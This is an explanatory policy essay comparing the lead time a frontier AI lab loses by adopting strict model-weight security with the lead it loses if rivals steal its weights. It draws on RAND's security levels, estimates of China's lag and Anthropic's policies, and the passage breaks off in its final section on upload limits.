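# Lead time lost to weight security versus lead time lost to weight theft

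## Model weights, security levels and the size of the lead

A company that trains one of the world's most capable AI models has to decide how closely to guard it. Strict security means isolated networks, few people with access and checks on what those people run, and it slows the company's own research from the first day. Looser security does little harm unless somebody steals the model, but a theft could give a rival months of progress in a single operation. Both slower research and theft shrink the company's lead, the number of months by which it reaches a given capability before anyone else. Researchers and policy writers disagree about which loss is larger, and no study has measured the two together. Most of the argument concerns American developers, who hold the lead, and Chinese developers, who follow closest behind.

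### What a thief gets and still lacks

A trained AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusting the weights until its outputs improve. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), explains that the weights deserve attention because they are the product of all the expensive inputs to a model, including processing power (compute), data and improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

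Reproducing the weights requires all of those ingredients, but somebody who copies the file needs only chips to run it on and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. RAND estimated the running cost in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words, and thought a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. The owner keeps its own copy but cannot monitor the stolen one, switch it off or stop the thief from removing its safeguards through further training. RAND cites leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024, and considers at least one of the two to have been among the best models of its day.

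Frontier weights run to terabytes, so an unauthorised copy is easier to notice or block than the leak of an architecture, which an engineer can memorise in outline.

Someone who stole a model's weights would still lack several things needed to use them, starting with chips. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model for anyone to download in July 2026, so K3 gives a fair indication of how useful weights are on their own. Chris McGuire, interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), pointed out that K3 is too large for an ordinary laptop or desktop and has to run on advanced chips, almost all of them from US firms. Chinese developers have far fewer of these chips to spare than US developers do. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute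 in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

The file also doesn't contain the knowledge needed to build the next model. That knowledge is in training code, data pipelines, the results of past experiments and what the staff who ran them know. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, makes a similar distinction. It says trade secrets help a developer build better systems but often take considerable work to use, while a thief can deploy stolen weights or train them further immediately.

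### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. With their help, it sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each class has a matching security level, defined as the protection a system needs against attackers in that class. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
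|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1): hobbyist hackers, and experienced ones who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | Weights on servers only, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and the lab's own insiders (OC3) | Interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of defence |
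| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state groups, which can mount more than 100 a year (OC4) | Isolated storage, hardware limits on the rate of output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority (OC5) | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The classes are based on estimates of people, time and money. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the definition of OC2, which uses as its benchmark one person with broad information security skills who spends several weeks and up to $10,000 on the operation. This attacker already has some tools but no existing access to the target.

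States have far larger budgets. RAND cites allegations that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, and a remark by the director of the FBI implying that China employs more than 175,000 hackers. States also reuse their tools, so each additional attack costs them much less than the development costs suggest. Of the 38 routes to the weights that RAND examined, eight are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but probably feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a lab that prepares only for criminals can leave those routes open to a state.

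RAND is more cautious about what the higher security levels can stop. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, but that one could only "plausibly" claim an SL5 system stops most top-priority ones. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Their views ranged from SL3 measures being enough against every attacker to no system ever seriously hindering an OC5 operation. RAND also expects SL4 to require much heavier sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it, so a lab could slow its own work with strict security and still lose the weights.

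Nobody appears to be near SL5 today. RAND judged it "currently not possible" in 2024 and expected that labs would need help from the national security community to reach it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), drafted with frontier labs and government partners, aims to keep SL5 possible for 2028 or 2029, which it says requires starting work now. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is more hopeful about running finished models. It says developers could build secure centers for this now with proven technology, if they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Those restrictions are workable for answering queries but poorly suited to research, where code changes every day.

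Outsiders know little about how well labs actually protect their weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes one developer's published framework, which asks for security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" once a model reaches certain thresholds for misuse, but a lab's actual security may be better or worse than its framework's target. Mahmood called current protection of weights "likely insufficient" and cited a 2025 report in which the firm Gladstone AI said that insiders believe states regularly steal frontier weights. Such beliefs are much weaker evidence than a documented theft. It seems safe to say that the leading labs are well below SL5, but not how far below.

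### How to measure a lead in months

To turn a difference in test scores into time, an analyst takes the follower's present score and looks up the date on which the leader first reached it:

lag = (date of the follower's model) − (date of the leader's first model with an equal or higher score)

Most published figures for China use some version of this. Many use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

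In Epoch's table of scores, DeepSeek-V3.2, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had come close in early April of that year with 144.0. The first American model in the table to exceed DeepSeek's score was OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.8 and came out on 16 April. DeepSeek was therefore 229 days, or about seven and a half months, behind.

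This estimate of the lag is uncertain because Epoch gives a range of 141.0 to 147.2 for the DeepSeek score. If the true score is at the bottom of that range, OpenAI's o3-mini had already matched it on 31 January, and the lag was ten months or more. If it is at the top, the first model to match it was xAI's Grok 4, from 9 July, and the lag was just under five months.

The measured lead also depends on the date of measurement. The follower's best score doesn't change between releases, so its lag grows by a month every month until it releases a better model. A lead measured on the day of a big Chinese release will look much smaller than one measured the week before.

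### Present estimates of China's lag

The most quoted figure comes from Epoch, which reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Mahmood told Congress in April 2026 that China was "about seven months" behind, but his footnote cites the same Epoch analysis, so writers who treat the two as separate findings are counting one measurement twice.

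A later figure from the same index looks smaller. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models, but the comparison leaves out any Chinese model with unpublished weights. The average gap was eight points on the index. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 the frontier had risen by about one and a half points a month, and at that pace an eight-point gap would equal more than five months. The lag may therefore have shrunk partly because the frontier is advancing faster, so that each month of lag represents a larger difference in capability.

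Governments have concentrated on cyber capabilities, meaning the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reports a joint test by the British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One part used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

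The two institutes gave scores but no figure in months. The "six months" often attached to their assessment is McGuire's reading of it in the Council on Foreign Relations interview, where he also put China six to eight months behind overall. That overall estimate is his expert judgement and not a result of the joint test, which covered only cyber capabilities and used a single benchmark for K3's aggregate score.

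UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), also from July, uses an explicit method to estimate the lag in months. It compares GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI) released in June, with older closed models. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on 70 short tasks, and matched Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on longer simulated attacks. That puts it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models of January to September 2025. UK AISI warns against applying the result to other capabilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cyber version of Epoch's index and places Z.AI's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

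*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), a news analysis published by Tom's Hardware in late November 2026, gave a higher figure of "up to nine months". This is a forecast with an upper bound, since the headline says that Chinese models "may fall behind" by that much. Comparing it with Epoch's average of seven months therefore doesn't show that the gap has grown by two months.

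Still, there are reasons to expect the lead to widen somewhat. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had yet to do so, partly because of better American safeguards against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it lost its computing power abroad. If that happened and each new model arrived as far behind as the last, Moonshot's lag would grow six months longer before each release than it does now.

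### Why the figures disagree

The measured size of the lead depends heavily on who picks the tests. Moonshot published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 19 on which K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Those results alone would suggest a lag close to zero. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, also found K3's scores on the standard benchmarks exceptionally strong, but noticed a brittleness in the model that they do not capture. The government testers used harder tasks in one field and found a wide gap.

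SPAR (2026), a small research project, found that the measured gap between the United States and China varies almost fivefold depending on the metric. It also found that labs report scores for their own models about five percentage points higher than independent testers do. This difference was not significantly larger for either country's labs, so self-reporting probably explains little of the disagreement between metrics. For general capability, a lag of four to eight months is a reasonable working estimate for 2026. A more precise estimate would have to specify the capability and the month.

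All of these estimates compare models that outsiders can test, but the leading labs also have stronger internal models. The estimates also measure the gap while the leader is working at full speed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic chips, talent and data) and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and returning staff. They wanted to know what the gap would be if American labs deliberately slowed down, which the current lag does not show. The same problem arises when a lab slows down for security, because rivals that depend on its models would also slow somewhat, while those that rely on their own work would not.

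## The case that theft costs more than security

A rival that steals the leader's weights depends on the leader more than other rivals do, because it gets whatever the leader had on the day of the theft. People who put security first therefore argue that a lab that moves faster by guarding its weights poorly is also doing research for its rival.

### From a stolen file to a lost lead

The case starts with the value of a lead, which Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, describes in military terms in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to World War II Marines facing medieval swordsmen. Three years is several times the lead that American developers have now.

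Other writers value a lead mostly as time to spend on safety. A developer eight months ahead can stop for almost eight months to test or repair its AI and still be first. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain why the ability to stop matters. The model compares the most capable AI a developer can handle safely with the most capable AI it has built. Once the second catches up with the first, the developer has to stop or accept the risk of continuing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before the next one replaces it.

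A theft can remove most of this time at once. The lead that remains afterwards depends on how long the thief needs to copy the weights and get them running, and hardly at all on how far ahead the leader was before. A lab that was four months ahead and a lab that was 12 months ahead end up in much the same position if each loses its best model. If L is the lead without a theft, r the lead left after one and p the chance that it happens, then:

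expected lead = (1 − p) × L + p × r

Suppose, for illustration, that a lab is eight months ahead, that a theft would leave it two months ahead, and that the chance of a theft is one in two. Its expected lead is five months. If it gains another two months by working faster, its expected lead rises only to six months, because each month gained adds half a month to the expected lead. Cutting the chance of theft to one in four would instead raise the expected lead from five months to six and a half, before subtracting the time lost to the extra security.

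An average of this kind also leaves out the fact that the rival gets the technology earlier. Suppose loose security lets the leader finish a dangerous model in January instead of July, and the rival steals it in February. The rival then has the model five months before there would otherwise have been anything to steal, and safety researchers have had less time to prepare for either country's copy.

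*The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026), a December post on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to a "superhuman automated researcher", a model that does AI research better than people can. Harjas argues that losing such a model would erase the American advantage "at the worst possible moment", because the labs would have no lead left to use for safety work when they needed it most.

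There are good reasons to think that stealing an automated researcher's weights would be worse than stealing an ordinary model's. The automated researcher could work out for the thief much of the know-how that doesn't come with an ordinary model's weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that AI models could help a thief with the practical work of running a stolen model. And if AI were improving itself quickly, a lead of a few months would mean a much larger gap in capability than it does today.

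But fast progress would also make the stolen copy obsolete sooner. A leader with many more chips could run many more automated researchers and pull away again, so the lasting damage would depend on how many chips the rival had and whether it could steal a second time.

*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, by Covino and Delaney for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, says that the real risk is the theft of internal models, not of public ones such as those behind ChatGPT. A rival can already put questions to a public model and train on the answers, but it cannot do this with a model the company has not released.

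Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument two years before Harjas. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he asks "who cares if GPT-4 weights are stolen" and says that what matters is being able to secure the far more powerful systems to come. This is a large concession, because it means that a lab could lose several models without losing much of its lead, and that the case for strict security rests on a few future ones.

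### Race behind better locks, or wait for them

People who accept this argument disagree about what to do next. Aschenbrenner wanted to lock down the labs so that the United States could win. Covino and Delaney think American investment and export controls on chips could maintain or even widen the lead if the government helps companies protect their internal models.

Amodei's June essay also proposes that the law should require developers of advanced models to meet strong security standards for their weights, regularly hire people to test their systems by attacking them, and work with the government against major threats. These requirements belong to a larger scheme, modelled on aviation safety, that includes compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous releases. He names no RAND level, so how much the standards would slow research would depend on how the government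 wrote them. Jack Clark, his colleague at Anthropic, had earlier made a narrower recommendation to Congress, for export restrictions on certain model weights (Clark, 2025). Those restrictions would bind companies that sell or share weights but would not prevent theft.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), another American think tank, gives two reasons why a company would need a law to make it protect its most valuable property. The company suffers only a fraction of the harm when a foreign state compromises its systems, and if it invests heavily in security on its own, it falls behind American competitors that don't. A lab could therefore reasonably choose weak security to protect its lead over other American labs, even if theft would reduce the country's lead over China and that were the larger loss for the country. A rule that covered every American lab would remove much of this problem, although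 it would still slow them all relative to China.

IFP's remedy is a national security "sprint" of two to three years, coordinated by the White House. It covers hardware, software, staff, buildings and the operations that connect them. Government agencies would give AI companies better techniques for auditing the code they rely on and develop ways to screen their employees. Every quarter, the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems with the methods of a hostile state, including insiders' passwords and previously unknown software flaws. The government would begin with small secure centers that run finished models but do not do their main training, then build full-scale SL5 centers for tens of billions of dollars.

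The proposal comes from people who worked on RAND's security levels. They call its aim "optionality", meaning that the country would have the tools for SL5 ready without having to use all of them immediately. They say this does not in itself slow AI progress, which is fair for developing the tools. But the slowdown begins when researchers have to work under them, so the proposal postpones the choice between speed and security.

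Harjas reaches a much stricter conclusion, that America should not let its labs push the frontier until they can withstand attacks by states. *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, is closer to this view than to his. It calls it a mistake to advance frontier models faster and lists better security among the things that would have to change first.

Waiting would take too long. IFP's sprint lasts two to three years, and the SL5 standard targets 2028 or 2029. If the American lead is four to eight months, a wait of two to three years would be three to nine times as long as the lead it is supposed to protect. A pause would also slow Chinese developers, since part of their progress comes from American models, but they would have to lose nearly all of that progress for the United States to still be ahead afterward. Harjas's rule makes more sense as a limit on automated-researcher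 models than as a halt to all frontier work.

Better security would not persuade Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum to support racing, because theft is only one of their objections to it. They define racing as prioritizing speed in order to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. Supporters of racing expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a small lead may not be enough. A country might need AI at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15, and a rival that can steal each new model will never be that far behind.

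They express this in a table of scores for two countries. At first, a country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. They cut the score for a mutual race to 1 because of the catastrophic risks. They then cut the score for racing alone to 3 because theft, sabotage and loss of control over the AI all make domination less likely. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

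The numbers in the table only rank the outcomes, and even after both cuts, racing is never the worse choice. If the other country holds back, a country gets 3 whether or not it races. If the other races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The risk of theft therefore weakens the case for racing here but doesn't defeat it. The paper's conclusion also depends on its further claim that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to race, an effect it proposes to support with deterrence and international agreements.

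Amodei's position has moved since June. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve, mainly so that work on their risks can keep up. At the end of November, Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had put this into practice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports a delay of at least six weeks to the company's next model to improve security and alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. A leading lab has therefore accepted a delay partly for security, but the six-week figure doesn't show how much of the delay was due to security alone.

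### Likely, usable and preventable

Slowing down for strict security to protect a lead makes sense only if a theft is likely, the thief could use the weights, and the security would stop the theft.

The best recent evidence on how likely theft is comes from a Financial Times story of early December 2026, summarised in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale, too low to stop skilled government hackers. Mehta (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, describes both as below level 3, but it reports the same story and isn't a second measurement.

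*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Gladstone AI, whose work Mahmood cited to Congress, goes further and calls all the frontier labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). Harjas describes how Hacktron, a security startup, broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts.

This evidence makes a successful intrusion quite believable. It is weaker evidence that anyone has taken frontier weights or soon will, because someone with an employee's account still has to find terabytes of data and move them out unnoticed. The lag is also slight evidence against routine theft. Chinese developers' own models would be unlikely to trail by four to eight months if the developers regularly used stolen frontier models, unless an intelligence service was keeping the stolen models to itself or nobody had the chips to run them.

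Chips matter for the second condition as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a rival could always catch up by stealing weights if it were skilled enough to use and improve them. In a 2026 policy paper on AI leadership, Anthropic says that Chinese labs have world-class talent and that a shortage of computing power holds them back. If that is right, a Chinese lab that stole a model would know how to use and improve it but could run far fewer copies than its owner.

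The people who make this case rely on opposite assumptions about whether theft can be prevented. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hold that nobody can currently stop a capable state from stealing a model, and that labs now at security levels 2 to 3 could not reach 4 or 5 through quick fixes over a few months. If that remained true, a large lead would be worth little, but strict security would also be a waste, since it would slow a lab down without preventing the theft. The arguments from IFP and Amodei depend on theft being preventable without slowing labs too much.

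Both assumptions could hold at different times, with theft unstoppable now and much harder in three years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow for this, saying that AI might help developers secure their systems if it turns out to help defenders more than attackers, which nobody yet knows. Imperfect security also has value, because any fall in the chance of theft raises the expected lead.

But even perfect protection of the weights would save only part of the lead. In its paper, Anthropic says that Chinese labs have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in export controls and through distillation, neither of which requires stealing weights. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that a state that tried to dominate others through AI would face sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on its data centers.

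They still want developers to guard their weights, mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors. Counting months of lead time doesn't capture that benefit, since such groups were never in the race. They also call balancing security and productivity a "wicked" problem, meaning that it has no clear test of success and each attempted solution can create new difficulties.

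## The case that strict security costs more than it saves

Some people who take theft seriously still think strict security would leave a lab worse off. One argument is that it would slow the lab so much that a less careful competitor would take the lead. Another is that weights are the wrong thing to guard, because a rival can get most of what it wants from a model's outputs, from staff who change jobs and from published research. The two arguments are independent, since a lab could fall behind by guarding the right thing, and a precaution that barely slows the lab is still wasted if rivals don't need to steal the weights.

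### Losing the lead to a less careful lab

A blunt version of the first argument comes from a LessWrong discussion about how labs should prepare for AI that makes AI research ten times faster. One participant wanted RAND's SL5 in place by then, meaning a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing over two years. Under RAND's definition, such an effort could involve about 1,000 experts, several years of work and a budget of up to $1 billion.

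Another commenter, who had worked in formal security, replied that no measures could protect a file in use against such an attacker for two years, and that labs would refuse the necessary isolation and supply-chain rules anyway. In the commenter's experience, people who asked for high assurance turned down the only measure that could provide it, then usually installed something much weaker and treated it as equivalent. The commenter wrote that the security labs would need, if it is possible at all, "would basically shut them down".

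The commenter added that a lab that shut itself down in this way would give up its position to whichever lab went without the security. The world's best weights would then belong to a different company and still be weakly protected. This is one anonymous person's judgement about an extremely demanding standard, and it includes no estimate of the slowdown. It doesn't rule out less demanding measures that make theft less likely without nearly eliminating it.

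How soon a slower lab would lose its lead depends on who is behind it. If security costs a lab a share s of its research speed while its rivals carry on as before, then:

time until the lead is gone = L / s

Suppose strict security slows a lab by 20 percent. A three-month lead over another American lab would be gone in 15 months, but an eight-month lead over Chinese developers would last 40. The only lab to adopt strict security is therefore likely to fall behind an American competitor long before it falls behind a Chinese one.

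Amodei's comments on Anthropic's recent six-week training delay give some idea of how a leading lab views lost lead time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead but only 12 to 23 percent of a 6-to-12-month lead.

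The lead time lost could be less or more than six weeks. A reader commenting on the post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of training and would have spent the time refining those models anyway. But *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei could extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

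### What Anthropic expected in 2024 and promises now

*The Checklist* (3 September 2024), an essay by the leader of a technical safety research group at Anthropic, describes security at AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) as "a rough upper limit" on what the company could adopt without heavily interfering with its work. Anthropic's ASL scale matched stricter safeguards to more capable models. The essay describes ASL-3 security as fairly close to good industry practice, while ASL-4 would have to stop all but the most sophisticated attacks by states. That description puts ASL-4 near RAND's SL4, so SL5 would be beyond the limit.

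The essay was a personal forecast, written before Anthropic had put even ASL-3 into practice, and its author expected most colleagues to disagree with at least a few of its major points. The author thought staying close to the frontier was perhaps the company's top priority at that stage, subject to demanding safety constraints. Someone who gave the frontier less priority might have accepted more interference.

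Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. In its February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy, it said it had managed this alone and at reasonable cost (Anthropic, 2026). It warned that this might not hold for higher levels, and that some protections it had once planned might be impossible without collective action.

Anthropic had also narrowed the ASL-3 standard in the month it took effect. On 14 May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, according to the list of changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). This looks like the kind of weakening the LessWrong commenter described. Anthropic's stated reason was that the few employees who might be able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risks ASL-3 was meant to address.

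The current version of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, no longer sets an ASL-4 standard for the company to meet. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, it recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". It says it cannot commit to this unilaterally, although in 2024 *The Checklist* suggested that Anthropic could just about manage protection near that level. Its own plans include research into unusual ways of stopping the best-resourced attackers, and central records of AI development that AI systems would search for security threats.

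Anthropic's reason is close to the LessWrong commenter's. It argues that if one developer paused to put protections in place and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The argument is about safety measures in general, and Anthropic does not estimate how much security would slow it down. The company also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, so its policy is better evidence of what protections a leading lab will agree to than of what protections one could manage.

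In the policy, Anthropic promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The delay would last as long as Anthropic needs to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so the company has committed to using up its lead for safety, but not to falling behind.

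### When every lab has to slow down

A law that slowed every leading American lab equally would remove each lab's risk of falling behind the others. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Amodei's latest proposal for such a law, which would block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

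Common rules could also reduce how much security each lab needs. Anthropic says that labs under a credible industry-wide regime would not have to protect their weights from one another, only from attackers outside it. An American regime would save little this way, because the strongest attackers are foreign states. An agreement that credibly bound China as well could save much more.

Labs can't easily inspect each other's defences, and one that secretly skimped on security would move faster. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a September 2026 agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but the agreement is voluntary. A company that suspects its competitors of cheating would have more reason to trust a law with outside inspectors. Such a law could still burden some labs more than others. For example, a lab that rents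 computing power from several cloud companies would probably have more to rebuild than one with its own data centers.

The American lead over China would still shrink. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risks of AI very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than that lead, and therefore probably requires international coordination. But Lifland is writing about the time needed to solve alignment, and security need not take up nearly as much. An eight-month lead would outlast the two to three years of IFP's security sprint at the illustrative slowdown of 20 percent, but it would be gone in eight months if security shut the labs down.

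A LessWrong commenter on *The Checklist* accepted that SL5 would be "a large tax", particularly if a lab adopted it in a hurry. But the commenter expected this burden to matter less once AI was greatly accelerating AI research, because by then national security would matter more and labs would be selling less to the public. This is a reasonable answer to worries about lost customers but a weaker one to worries about slower research, since a lab would lose more progress from a week's delay when research was moving faster.

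### Whether weights are the right thing to guard

The second argument is that securing the weights protects only a small part of the lead if rivals can learn what they need in other ways. This would apply even if security caused little delay.

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, supports much of this reasoning but not its conclusion. Toner is interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and was on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She told the committee in April that there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models, but that distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they are so close behind. She called Chinese researchers "genuinely innovative" and warned against making policy as if China's progress came only from theft.

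Toner divides a lab's valuable property into the models themselves and the algorithms, data and hardware that go into them. Her examples of known thefts all concern those ingredients. An intruder took information about OpenAI's methods from its internal communications in 2023, a Google employee copied files largely about the company's chips, and hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading labs. Weights may be missing from these examples because thieves find other things easier to take or more useful, because labs guard weights better, or because nobody has detected or disclosed a weights theft. The Mercor hackers took roughly as much data as a thief would need to copy a frontier model.

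She disagrees with the wrong-target argument about how much a theft would be worth. She says distillation can help a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, but it cannot copy a whole model. Only the weights give a thief all of the model's abilities at once. She therefore calls models a lab's "crown jewels" and wants companies to protect everything else as well.

An example with invented numbers shows how these protections depend on each other. Suppose that a leader would be 12 months ahead if nothing leaked, and that distillation, departing staff and stolen methods reduce its lead to eight. As in the earlier example, weight theft would leave it two months ahead with or without those other leaks.

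| | Lead if the weights stay safe | Lead if a rival steals them |
|---|---|---|
| Other leaks remain open | 8 months | 2 months |
| The lab closes the other leaks | 12 months | 2 months |

Closing the other leaks gains the leader four months if the weights stay safe and nothing if a rival steals them. Keeping the weights safe gains six months while the other leaks are open and ten months once they are closed. The other leaks do make weight security less valuable, but a lab also has a reason to close them, because each kind of protection gains more time when the other is in place.

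Weights would be the wrong thing to secure if other leaks had already left the leader with little lead to lose. The present gap of four to eight months already reflects the distillation, hiring and copying that have happened so far. If the gap is only four months, a theft that left the leader two months ahead would shorten the lead by only two months. The argument is therefore stronger for public models when the gap is small than for internal models that rivals have not been able to query.

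The example also covers only one moment. A stolen model goes out of date, while a stolen method can improve every model the rival trains afterwards. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner warns that labs are already developing the crucial methods, even if the weights that matter most will come later. *The Checklist* suggests that research findings could be much harder to protect than weights, because a finding can fit in a few sentences and people who leave will remember it.

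Capping how much data can leave a building would do almost nothing to protect such findings. Restricting which employees can see which projects would protect both methods and weights but interfere more with research. A lab that accepted the wrong-target argument and moved its security effort from weights to methods might therefore slow down more.

Toner also warns that measures aimed only at distillation could restrict what American companies sell or divert resources from more serious threats. A program aimed only at weights could do the same. She wants companies to have clearer legal authority to vet and monitor staff, but asks for "a scalpel" because foreign researchers contribute so much to American AI. If heavy-handed vetting drove them away, the labs would slow down somewhat and competitors might gain some of the researchers' knowledge.

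### Criminals, terrorists and the level they call for

Neither argument rebuts the case that Hendrycks and colleagues make for keeping weights from terrorists and other rogue actors. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also describes protecting weights as a way to prevent catastrophic misuse. The filters that stop a public model from helping with weapons run on the company's service, so a thief could run the model without them.

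This is a good reason for a lab to reach SL3, the level meant for such attackers, but a much weaker reason to reach SL5. The main exception is a model that could do the work of the few experts able to design new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 protection across the industry for such models, since well-funded groups might try to steal them.

Theft may not even be the most likely route to misuse. Anthropic reasoned, when it narrowed its ASL-3 standard in 2025, that large numbers of people were more likely to get access to an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats its safeguards, than through stolen weights. Securing the weights also gives only temporary protection if another developer later publishes an equally capable model. Epoch put the average lag for open-weight models in early 2026 at four months, so secure weights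 might keep a dangerous ability from criminals for only about that long, unless developers or governments held back the open models too.

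## The case for cheap limits now and strict security held ready

A lab can require two people to approve any access to its model weights. This takes a few minutes each time and makes it much harder for one dishonest or hacked employee to copy the file. Moving all research onto an isolated network stops far stronger attackers but changes how everyone works every day. Because measures differ so much in the protection they give for the research time they take up, some writers reject the choice between strict and loose security. They want labs to adopt measures that barely slow research now, and to prepare the more disruptive ones for the models that will justify them.

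### Making a theft slow

An upload limit caps how much data can leave a data center. It may help protect the weights without slowing the lab much, because the weights fill an enormous file, while the text a lab sends to its customers is small.

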